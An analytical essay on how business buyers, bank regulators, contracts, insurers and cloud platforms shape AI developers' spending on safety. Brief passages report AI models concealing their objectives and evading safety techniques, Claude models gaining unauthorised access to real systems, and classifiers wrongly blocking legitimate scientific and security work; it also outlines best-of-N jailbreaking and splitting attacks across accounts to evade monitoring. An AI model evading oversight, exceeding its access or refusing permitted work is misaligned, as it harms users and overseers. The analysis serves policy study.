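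This framework isn't binding either. It creates no new regulatory expectations for banks but indicates what examiners may look at, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, had already argued in response to the April text that banks remain responsible for the risks of these systems. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) described examiners asking about these risks in routine examinations in June. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that by September state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had their own list of questions and documents.

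These examiners check the bank, which then passes their questions to the developer. The developer's staff have to supply test results, explain changes between versions and document how customers can log what an agent does. The bank can test the model itself on past cases, but it can't see how the model was trained. Even if the bank tries 1,000 old disputes and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.3% (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases). At 2,000 replies a day, that would be about six serious errors daily. The bank's tests could also miss a model that behaves differently outside them.

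### The contract

Lawyers then agree on each side's obligations. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bar the company from training models on a business customer's content. To comply, Anthropic has to keep business data separate from its training data and be able to show that it does, which takes engineering work. A US hospital needs a further agreement in which the developer accepts duties under health privacy law, and the government can fine the developer for breaching them. Some buyers also want zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their prompts and outputs, but this makes misuse harder to detect.

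Developers also offer indemnities, promises to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) commit the company to protecting API customers if a third party claims that a model's output infringes its intellectual property. If the bank's letters contained a publisher's text, OpenAI would deal with the publisher's claim. The protection lapses in some cases, and ConductAtlas, a site that analyses contract terms, advises customers to document their use of OpenAI's citation, filtering and safety features to keep it. That gives a bank a financial reason to leave those features switched on. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, Anthropic's indemnity excludes a customer's changes to outputs and combinations of outputs with other companies' technology or content.

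An intellectual property indemnity does not cover wrong answers. If Claude wrongly tells a cardholder that she has missed a deadline, the bank has to put things right. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause, found in three software contracts, that warns customers to check factual claims in outputs independently. Writing this clause costs far less than training a more accurate model.

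Other safety terms bind the buyer. Anthropic requires customers to follow its usage policy, and OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing its safety measures. The developers wrote those terms to control their customers, so the terms are poor evidence that customers want more safety.

Service-level terms set a minimum uptime, the share of time a service must be running, whether or not its answers are correct. VendorBenchmark, a consultancy that reviewed 218 business AI contracts signed between 2024 and 2026, found an average of 99.5% in standard terms and 99.9% or more in negotiated ones. Over a 30-day month, 99.5% allows 3.6 hours of downtime and 99.9% allows 43 minutes. Meeting the stricter figure takes spare computing capacity and engineers on call at night. A provider that misses the minimum usually credits the customer's bill. In one schedule that Compute Law Blog lists, a customer gets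 a credit of 30% of the month's bill if uptime is between 95% and 99%. A bank that spends $50,000 a month would get a $15,000 credit, however much the outage cost it.

### Insurance

A cautious bank may also ask what insurance the seller has. Ordinary policies can exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* also describes significant gaps in standard cover. It cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though few people had used the technology at the start of that period.

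Specialist policies fill part of the gap. In February 2026 ElevenLabs became the first company to insure an AI agent through AIUC, and established insurers back the policy. TBPN Digest describes cover for leaked data and for financial losses from invented answers. AgentInsured also lists copyright claims, harmful or defamatory content and faulty tool use.

Insurance can put a dollar value on a safety improvement, which a certificate does not. Suppose the refund agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. Expected claims are $20,000 a year, and a fix that halved the chance would cut a fair premium by $10,000. The agent's seller could compare that saving with the cost of the fix. In practice, insurers have few past claims for estimating the 2%, so AIUC relies on audits against its own standard.

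AIUC profits when it certifies more agents and loses money when certified agents cause claims. Its founders argue that the risk of these losses keeps the audits honest, but this works only if AIUC itself bears enough of them. The company also has a tie to an AI developer, as one of its first investors was Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025).

No insurance policy of this kind covers the largest harms. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer pays nothing for losses above a policy's limit, so it has no reason to lower the premium for a model that makes those losses less likely.

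### Monitoring in use

The bank approves a particular version of a model, but the developer may replace that version within months. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework lists steps a bank may take, including reassessing the model after any material change and monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Staff might read 50 of the day's replies, count complaints and practise switching the refund agent off. The bank's internal auditors check that staff do this, and examiners may review the auditors' work.

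The developer's part is to give notice of changes, disclose outages publicly and respond to errors the bank reports. Buyers could also demand a right to audit changes of model version, but VendorBenchmark found that developers rarely offer one and customers rarely ask for it. A consultancy's collection of contracts is unlikely to be a random sample. Its clients are probably more careful than most buyers, so other buyers probably ask for this right even less often.

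A business customer, such as a bank, can monitor only its own conversations. If a criminal divides the work of a cyberattack among twenty accounts at different companies, each company may see only a request that looks innocent. Only the developer can connect these requests, and no single customer has much reason to pay for the team that would do it.

### How buyers rank safety against price and capability

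Most surveys of business buyers come from firms with a financial interest in the results. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025. Over the previous year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and only 11% had changed supplier. Menlo concluded that buyers switch for performance, not price. Also in 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, asked 100 chief information officers how they choose models. It reported that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability.

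The two results suggest somewhat different conclusions, and neither measures demand for safety in the broad sense. A chief information officer who stresses "security" is probably thinking of the company's own data. Someone who ranks "performance" first may count accuracy as part of it, so that answer could include some demand for reliability.

Analysts' descriptions are no more precise. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* lists cost and trust among business buyers' concerns, but "trust" could mean anything from privacy to steady prices. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's strength with businesses to its coding product, Claude Code, which customers have built into their software processes and compliance systems. A bank that has spent nine months approving one model would be reluctant to repeat the process for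 a rival, even a somewhat safer one. Strict purchasing checks can therefore protect a developer from competition once it has passed them.

An experiment could give better evidence than these sources of what business buyers would pay for safety. Researchers would repeatedly ask buyers to choose between two models that differ in price, accuracy and safety, then estimate from those choices what buyers would pay for each feature. They would need to describe each kind of safety separately, because a buyer might pay a lot for fewer leaks of its own data and nothing for a lower risk of a cyberattack on someone else. Such experiments with business buyers of AI are hard to find.

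### What Anthropic tells investors about its customers

In its S-1, Anthropic links its revenue to enterprise customers' expectations of "safety, reliability, and compliance", and warns that a perceived lapse could hurt its sales disproportionately. This is probably because it has marketed itself as the careful developer, and customers who chose it for that reason would be the first to reconsider. About a quarter of its revenue came from five customers, so losing one of them would have cost it an average of about $1.7 billion over the first nine months of 2026.

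This is weak evidence that customers can affect safety spending. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and the warning includes no estimate of how likely the risk is. It also groups safety with two things that businesses plainly want for themselves.

Customers respond to the risks they perceive, so a developer can lose sales over a harmless incident that looks bad and keep them after a dangerous one that nobody notices. It might even lose sales by publishing research that shows its model deceiving people, while a rival that never ran the test loses none. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Securities law gave Anthropic a reason to disclose this that it would not have had in a sales brochure.

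Keeping to safety rules can also drive customers away. According to Nolan, the filing warns that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude may lead some customers to delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts.

### Whether these requirements raise safety spending

Business customers clearly raise some of a developer's spending on safety. Without them, a developer would need fewer security auditors and less staff time for questionnaires, and could probably use less reliable servers. It is harder to tell whether a developer gains anything by exceeding their requirements.

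Suppose three developers answer the bank's questionnaire. The first has no SOC 2 report, so the bank drops it. The bank then scores the other two out of ten on accuracy in its own test (weighted 50%), price (30%) and ease of installation (20%). Developer B gets 8, 6 and 7, for a weighted score of 7.2. Developer C gets 7 on all three, for a score of 7.0, so the bank chooses B. C may have spent $100 million more than B on finding out whether its models hide information from their overseers, but the bank's score doesn't include that work.

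A small change to the weights would reverse the result. If the bank moved 10 percentage points from price to evidence of safety, and scored B 4 and C 9 on that evidence, C would win by 7.2 to 7.0. When rivals are this close, business customers could affect the outcome by giving safety a small weight after the first stage, as long as they could tell a 4 from a 9. Existing certificates don't help with that, since every company that passes gets the same one.

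Buyers' requirements can become stricter. Aguardic, a vendor that writes about AI compliance, says that SOC 2 began as something progressive companies did by choice and within a few years became a condition of selling to large businesses. It expects the same to happen with AIUC-1. Vendors have an interest in predicting this, but the history of SOC 2 makes it believable. If buyers began requiring attack tests for every agent, developers would have to spend more on resisting prompt injection, at least until their agents passed.

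Even so, passing an audit costs a large developer little relative to its revenue, because one audit serves thousands of customers. A hypothetical $50 million compliance programme would equal about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue for those nine months. Compliance takes a larger share of revenue at a start-up with $20 million in sales, which may be why large companies seldom complain about certificates.

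The checks are limited more by their narrow scope than by their cost. Almost all of them concern privacy, security, uptime and errors that hurt the buyer. AgentCertified points out that AIUC-1 omits several duties in the European Union's AI Act, including transparency to users and assessments of the effect on people's fundamental rights. Those duties protect people who are not party to the sale, so a US buyer has little commercial reason to ask for them.

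Some of the work done to meet business customers' requirements also helps with larger risks. Access controls that stop an employee from reading a bank's data may also make it harder for a spy to copy the model. Engineers who test whether an outsider can take over an AI agent that handles refunds learn something about controlling agents in general.

Bank regulators have also begun to ask about dangers beyond a single bank's losses. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that US supervisors want to know whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. Some of the article's sources fear that cyberattacks or rogue agents could undermine global financial stability. If a bank needs evidence from its supplier to answer, the developer could have to involve its research staff, which it wouldn't do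 for an ordinary questionnaire. But much of the regulators' effort goes towards making sure banks can survive a failure. European supervisors are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, and banks will spend mostly on backup systems and their own staff to do so.

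## Models sold through cloud platforms

A business that buys a model through a cloud platform avoids some of the work of taking on a new supplier. Microsoft advertises Claude on its cloud, Azure, partly by saying that customers can keep the billing, access controls and governance policies they already use. But the developer and the cloud firm can each leave safety work to the other.

Cloud firms resell access to developers' AI models, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock. They also build AI assistants into office suites such as Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, where one price covers email, documents and AI.

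### One request on Bedrock

Suppose a hospital uses Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock to summarise notes from its crisis line. A nurse pastes in a note about a caller who threatened to hurt his brother.

Fable 5 runs only if the customer lets Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, keep prompts and outputs and have its staff review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. If the hospital has chosen zero data retention, Bedrock returns an error in response to its request.

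If the hospital has switched on Guardrails, an optional AWS product, the note then goes through the filters the hospital chose. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that when a filter blocks a prompt, the customer pays for the check but not for the model. A filter for violent content could easily block this note, even though the nurse is only doing her job. AWS gives crisis notes as an example of legitimate work that safety mechanisms can't distinguish from malicious use.

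If the note passes, Claude may still refuse it because of how Anthropic trained the model. Fable 5 also has extra classifiers, programs that screen prompts and outputs for knowledge with both helpful and dangerous uses. Anthropic pays for this work and has to recover the cost through token prices. Microsoft says customers on Foundry, its service for buying models, don't pay for input that these classifiers refuse.

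Guardrails then checks Claude's summary. If it blocks the summary, the hospital pays for both checks and for a summary that the nurse never sees.

AWS keeps the note and the summary for up to 30 days and runs automated abuse detection on them. Its staff may read anything the detection flags. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* exempts some large customers until the end of 2026 under the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme. It also makes customers responsible for what they put into Bedrock and what the models generate, so the hospital is responsible if Claude's summary leaves out the threat and nobody warns the brother.

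### Who sees the logs

The answer depends on the cloud and the model. The table draws on documents from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and on Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

| What the customer buys | Who runs the model | Who can review stored prompts | The cloud firm's own filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Optional and paid |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google | Google and Anthropic | Optional, with a free allowance |
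| Claude on Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | None built in as of May 2026 |
| OpenAI's models on Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | On by default |

A hospital that switched from an OpenAI model to Claude on Microsoft's Foundry platform would keep the same billing and login but lose Microsoft's built-in content filter. In May 2026 Microsoft told customers to set up their own filtering because Foundry "doesn't provide built-in content filtering for Claude models". Another Microsoft page describes default protections for "all models" except audio ones. A buyer who read only that page could launch a chatbot believing that Microsoft was filtering it. Anthropic's safeguards would still apply, but they don't include the hospital's own rules, such as a ban on discussing doses.

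Microsoft also evaluates the models it sells directly but not Anthropic's, and recommends that customers test every model themselves. A small clinic probably won't.

Some customers object to the developer processing their prompts. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner on Reddit who says a client, a big Dutch bank, bars Anthropic's models on Foundry. Anthropic processes the prompts itself there, and in July it offered no European data zone. This is only one anonymous comment, but it fits the earlier pattern of banks asking mostly about their own data.

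### What a guardrail costs and how well it works

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists a price of $0.15 per 1,000 text units for content filters and the same price for blocking topics the customer has ruled out. A text unit is up to 1,000 characters. In AWS's example, a customer-service chatbot answers 1,000 questions an hour, with 200 characters in each question and 1,500 in each answer. Each exchange uses three text units, so the two filters together cost $0.90 an hour.

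The table compares this with the cost of the model, assuming four characters per token and excluding any standing instructions. Google's price comes from Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, which describes a filter for prompt injection, data leaks and harmful content. The filter is free for the first 2 million tokens a month and then costs $0.10 per million.

| Item | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $5.78 |
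| GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model | $0.51 |
| Two Bedrock filters | $0.90 |
| Model Armor, after the free allowance | $0.04 |

The Bedrock filters add about 16% to the cost of running the chatbot on Claude Sonnet 5. On GPT-5.6 Luna, they cost nearly twice as much as the model itself. Customers who choose a cheap model to save money therefore have the strongest incentive to leave off the filters, which AWS makes optional.

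In December 2024, AWS cut the price of content filters by 80% and of topic blocking by 85%, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*. At the old prices, the two filters would have cost the chatbot's owner $5.25 an hour. Customers may now spend less on filters while screening more conversations, so guardrail revenue is a poor measure of how much protection customers have.

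Buyers know far more about what filters cost than about how often they fail. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* reports that AWS has claimed 99% accuracy for its Automated Reasoning checks, which test a model's answers against rules drawn from the customer's own policies. That figure comes from the seller and doesn't measure how well the ordinary content filters work.

Even when a check is 99% accurate, many of its warnings can be false if most answers are correct. Suppose 20 of the chatbot's 1,000 answers each hour are wrong, and the check is 99% accurate on both right and wrong answers. It would catch about 20 wrong answers and also flag about 10 correct ones, so a third of its warnings would be false. A hospital with staff to review 30 answers an hour may accept that, but a shop might switch the check off.

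### Microsoft's safety ranking

A cloud catalogue could help buyers compare the safety of models. In June 2025, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety* cited a Financial Times report that Microsoft would add safety to its model rankings. Liu (2025) announced the launch of the safety rankings that month in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*. They launched as a public preview, an unfinished version open to customers.

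The main score comes from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical weapons and harassment. Microsoft measures how often each model produces the harmful content requested, so a lower score is better. A chart plots safety against quality, and a bank could use it to find the most capable model that meets a minimum level of safety.

The test is fairly easy. Microsoft sends the requests directly, without the tricks a determined criminal would use to disguise them. The original HarmBench evaluation used 16 attack methods, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. Stanford marks the test as saturated, which usually means the best models score too close to the limit to tell apart. With the 400 requests in Stanford's version, a model that fails 8 and one that fails 12 are one percentage point apart, which could easily be chance.

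A separate ranking compares models on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Models with more of this knowledge rank lower, although a drug company might want a model that knows a lot of chemistry. Liu acknowledges that no single public test captures a model's safety and that such tests can overstate or understate it.

The Financial Times report predicted that the ranking would influence which models customers chose. Testing this would require Microsoft's usage data, ideally for models with similar prices and quality but different safety scores. Any effect was probably small at first. The ranking was still in preview in April 2026, and Microsoft gave priority to models it sells directly, so some models a bank was considering may not have been on it.

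Refusing to sell a model puts much more pressure on its developer than ranking it low. According to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), Microsoft offered xAI's Grok 4 only to selected customers in August 2025, after testers reported "ugly" safety findings. xAI might lose a few cautious buyers over a low ranking, but a restricted launch shuts out most of Azure's customers until Microsoft is satisfied. This is only one case, and a cloud firm that wants a popular model in its catalogue may be less strict.

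### AI inside an office suite

When an AI assistant is sold as part of an office suite, customers can't show through their purchases how much they value its safety. Suppose a law firm pays $40 a month per employee for a suite, and values the email and documents at $35 and the assistant at $12. Of that $12, $3 is for safeguards that stop the assistant from revealing one client's files to another.

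| | Value with safeguards | Value without safeguards | Price | Without safeguards, the firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole suite | $47 | $44 | $40 | Renews |
| Assistant sold alone | $12 | $9 | $10 | Cancels |

If the supplier removed the safeguards from the suite, the firm would be worse off but would still renew, so the supplier's revenue from the firm wouldn't change. The supplier would lose only customers who were already close to leaving. It might notice lawyers using the assistant less, or hear complaints, but it couldn't tell from either how much the safeguards were worth.

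Guardrails are also bundled with other services. Google includes Model Armor in some subscriptions to its cloud security service, with an allowance of 3 billion tokens a month. Screening that many tokens would cost about $300 if bought separately, so the allowance can hardly affect a large company's decision to subscribe.

The costs of safety work are as hard to see as the benefits. If a cloud firm reported all its research spending as one figure of $30 billion a year, a $200 million safety team for its office assistant would be 0.7% of the total, and outsiders wouldn't notice if the firm halved the team. Some of the relevant work isn't in an AI budget at all. An engineer who blocks malicious emails also protects an email-reading assistant from prompt injection, but her salary probably counts as email security.

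A cloud firm's large budget can also protect safety work. The firm can keep paying its safety team through a bad year, whereas a start-up that loses a big customer may have to cut its team within weeks.

A cloud firm that bundles other companies' models into its suite isn't always responsible for everything in it. Microsoft says its online services include some preview models from Anthropic that require data retention, and that Anthropic handles this data independently under its own commercial terms. An administrator has to enable these models separately, but employees who use them may not know that a second company is involved.

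### The cloud firm's greater exposure

A cloud firm has more to lose from an AI scandal than a developer with the same AI revenue, because it could also lose sales of its other services. If a leak drove away 1% of all customers, a cloud firm with $100 billion in yearly revenue, $5 billion of it from AI, would lose $1 billion a year. A developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue, all from AI, would lose $50 million. The cloud firm would therefore be willing to pay up to 20 times as much to prevent the same leak.

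This overstates the difference, because companies find it hard to leave an office suite or move their records to another cloud. But if the cloud firm lost only 0.1% of its customers, it would still lose $100 million, twice as much as the developer. For visible failures that customers would blame on the cloud firm, the risk of such losses probably outweighs the missing price signal.

A company's size also affects how much it would spend to prevent a catastrophe. A company would pay at most 1% of its value to remove a 1% chance of its own destruction, or $10 billion if it is worth $1 trillion. That is still far less than the harm a catastrophe could do to everyone else.

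A cloud firm's exposure also depends on whether it gets blamed when a model causes harm. Microsoft classes Claude on Foundry as a "Non-Microsoft Product", which may limit its legal responsibility, but newspapers might still blame Microsoft. The incentive for safety is probably strongest when an assistant carries the cloud firm's own name.

### Whether selling through clouds adds safety spending

Cloud sales probably increase total spending on product safety. Amazon and Google have built filters that they sell for use with rivals' models as well as their own, and many customers couldn't have built anything similar. Customers pay for much of this filtering, so that spending wouldn't appear in the developer's safety budget.

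Other work has moved from developers to platforms. Before Fable 5, developers could not see what customers sent to their models on Bedrock. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models on every platform (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). At first, Fable 5 customers on Bedrock had to let Anthropic keep and review their prompts (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026). By October AWS had taken over the review, and the prompts no longer left its systems. Anthropic's rule created this new work for both companies, and a customer such as a hospital buying summaries of crisis notes had no reason to ask for it.

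The change also left a gap in detecting attacks split across platforms. If a criminal uses Claude on both Bedrock and Foundry for one cyberattack, even Anthropic may fail to connect the requests, because AWS reviews those on Bedrock and Anthropic reviews those on Foundry. The two companies could still warn each other about suspicious customers without sharing prompts, but neither can read all the prompts. Bedrock normally keeps no prompts sent to older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, so AWS would have to spot the attack as it happened.

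The standard filters aren't designed for the gravest misuse either. Microsoft's default guardrails screen for violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate, but not for cyber, biological or chemical dangers, which are left mainly to the developer's training and classifiers. Alignment research also falls mainly to the developer, since no filter on AWS's price list tests whether a model hides information from its overseers. The developer has to fund that work from what remains after the cloud firm takes its share of the sale.

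## When customers ask for weaker safeguards

The checks that businesses make before buying mostly lead developers to add protections. But a safeguard can also reduce a customer's privacy, slow its work or block a use it wants, and the customer may then ask for a weaker one, much as some consumers prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In 2026, banks and law firms pressed Anthropic over stored conversations, and the US Defense Department pressed it over military uses. Anthropic changed its rule for the banks and law firms but refused the Defense Department.

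### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began applying a 30-day data retention rule to prompts and outputs on its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 is on general sale with extra safeguards, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations the company already kept. It did affect organisations with zero data retention, and according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, it overrode their existing agreements.

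Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one works. If each version has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 versions will. A filter that discards each request after checking it can't connect the attempts, but a program with access to the logs could easily find 300 versions of one question from the same account.

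Logs can also link the parts of an attack that is split across several requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy gives the example of a question about weaknesses in a company's software and a later one about remote access tools. Logs also help customers whose passwords or API keys have been stolen. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) notes that Anthropic has seen thieves use stolen keys against the customer's own systems and caught several of them only by looking across requests.

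This is good evidence for keeping logs in general, but weaker evidence for the June rule. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Zero data retention remained available for those models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. The safeguards may have deterred criminals, criminals may have preferred models with fewer safeguards, or Anthropic may have missed some activity.

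### Why regulated firms objected

Suppose a lawyer pastes a memo about a client's planned takeover into Fable 5, and a classifier wrongly flags it as dangerous. Under the June rule, one of a small group of approved reviewers at Anthropic could read it. The reviewer couldn't copy or download the memo, and a tamper-proof log would record the access. But the law firm may still have broken its duty of confidentiality, because someone outside the firm has seen the memo.

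Banks have similar duties over unpublished financial information, and drug companies over reports of side effects. Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that a business may have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts if it lets another firm hold its data. Anthropic can also keep content it flags for up to two years, which CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* identifies as a further conflict with client confidentiality.

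Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, also declined to run its verified tests, because Anthropic would have kept the tests' secret questions. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* links to a report that Microsoft limited its employees' use of the model. None of these accounts gives a figure for the lost sales.

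Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which scans for patterns across requests and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the underlying text. Customers can hold the data themselves, or OpenAI can store it in encrypted form. Businesses that disliked Anthropic's rule could now hope to get both privacy and a leading model from its main rival.

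### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, 13 days after OpenAI's preview. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. That work probably took longer than 13 days, so OpenAI may have sped up the change but is unlikely to have prompted it.

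Under the new system, customers can keep their prompts and outputs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems still search that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The team reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

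The system wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 in the meantime. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this offer to customers' internal business applications and allows Anthropic to withdraw it.

| | June rule | Temporary offer from September | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where prompts and outputs stay | With Anthropic or the cloud firm, for 30 days | Nowhere, unless flagged | In the customer's cloud storage |
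| Automated checks on each request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring across stored requests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who reviews what the monitoring flags | Approved reviewers | – | The customer's staff |

The public beta opened on 23 November, also to eligible customers only. So for almost twelve weeks, some of Anthropic's largest customers could use its best generally available model without the monitoring that Anthropic had called essential in August. These customers may be among the least likely to attack anyone, but a thief who stole one of their keys could also have used the model without that monitoring.

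By late November, customers could use the system directly through Anthropic, on Amazon Bedrock and on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry was due to follow. Amazon and Google run the monitoring on the versions of Claude that they operate. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else and also covers Fable 5.2, which was added to the list on 9 November.

### What the compromise costs

Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud firm for storage, access and transfers. The storage should cost very little. A bank that sends Fable 5.1 a billion tokens a day would pay about $300,000 a month at $10 per million tokens. At four bytes per token, a month of this text would fill 120 gigabytes, which would cost $2.40 to store at 2 cents per gigabyte.

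Staff time costs much more. If the monitoring produced 40 cases a month and each took an analyst three hours at $100 an hour, the bank would spend $12,000, or 4% of its bill for those tokens. Under the June rule, Anthropic or the cloud firm did this work. The compromise therefore moved some safety spending from the developer to its customers.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers with the new arrangement also lose the ability to submit large jobs in batches or run agents on Anthropic's hosted service. Those who hold their own encryption keys also lose a feature that makes Fable answer in a fixed format that other software can read.

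The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim. A bank that learns that a thief is using its API key, or that one of its AI agents has broken into a database without permission, will want to stop it. This protection matters, because on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. But if the customer is the attacker, the alert goes to the people responsible for the attack, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Limiting the system to eligible organisations reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

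It is also unclear whether the monitoring can connect the parts of an attack split among several companies, each with its own storage. DeepLearning.AI's article points out that software that scans a conversation has to be able to read it, wherever it is stored, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design. For now, customers and other outsiders have to trust what both developers say about privacy and detection.

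### The cost of false alarms

Some customers object to safeguards that interfere with their work. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky question about computer security, biology or chemistry, they can block it and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester. That figure includes questions that were correctly flagged, and users may still get a useful answer from the older model, so it doesn't measure how often requests are wrongly refused.

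Real attackers are even rarer than a chatbot's wrong answers, so most of these interventions probably affect innocent people. Suppose 20 of every million sessions are malicious. At a strict setting, a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. The developer could make it less sensitive:

| | Malicious sessions caught | Malicious sessions missed | Innocent sessions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
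| Strict setting | 19 | 1 | About 10,000 |
| Looser setting | 16 | 4 | About 1,000 |

The looser setting would spare about 9,000 innocent sessions and miss three more malicious ones. Customers would notice the fewer mistakes almost at once, while the harm from the missed sessions would fall mainly on people who aren't customers and so can't cancel an account in response. A developer that listened only to its customers would choose the looser setting even if one of those three sessions could lead to a disaster.

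False alarms are also concentrated among a few kinds of customer. If 3% of sessions came from biologists, chemists and security engineers, and the classifiers interrupted half of those sessions, only 1.5% of all sessions would be affected. The overall rate could stay well below 5% while a vaccine laboratory lost access to Fable 5 for half its work. A security engineer has a similar problem if she asks how an attacker might exploit a flaw so that she can test her repair, because a criminal could ask the same question.

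Both customers would have a good reason to try a rival's model. If the laboratory spends $500,000 a month and leaves because of the interruptions, the developer loses $6 million a year in revenue. The developer can avoid some of this loss by approving trusted users. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to selected partners, including the US government and approved biology researchers. But Anthropic has to pay staff to vet them, and a small laboratory that hasn't been approved still has to use Fable 5.

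Classifiers also use computing power, and the prices of general-purpose filters give a rough idea of how much. At Fable 5's prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, the customer-service chatbot from the earlier Bedrock example would cost $19.25 an hour to run. Amazon's two filters would add about 5% to that, and Google's Model Armor about 0.2%. Classifiers that recognise dangerous biology may well need a larger model and cost more.

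Fable 5's token prices include the cost of its classifiers, so even a law firm that never asks about viruses helps pay for them. The few percent this adds to the price probably matters less to the developer than losing a laboratory as a customer, at least while customers choose mainly on performance.

Customers' complaints seem to have had some effect. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic's statement that it had taken steps to address feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company described the safeguards in Fable 5.1 as improved. Better classifiers can reduce false alarms without letting more attackers through, and developing them is safety spending that customers reward. Outsiders would need the rates of false alarms and missed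 attacks, before and after the change, to tell whether the classifiers improved or were just set to block less.

### The Defense Department and "all lawful purposes"

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. The two sides later disagreed about how the department could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

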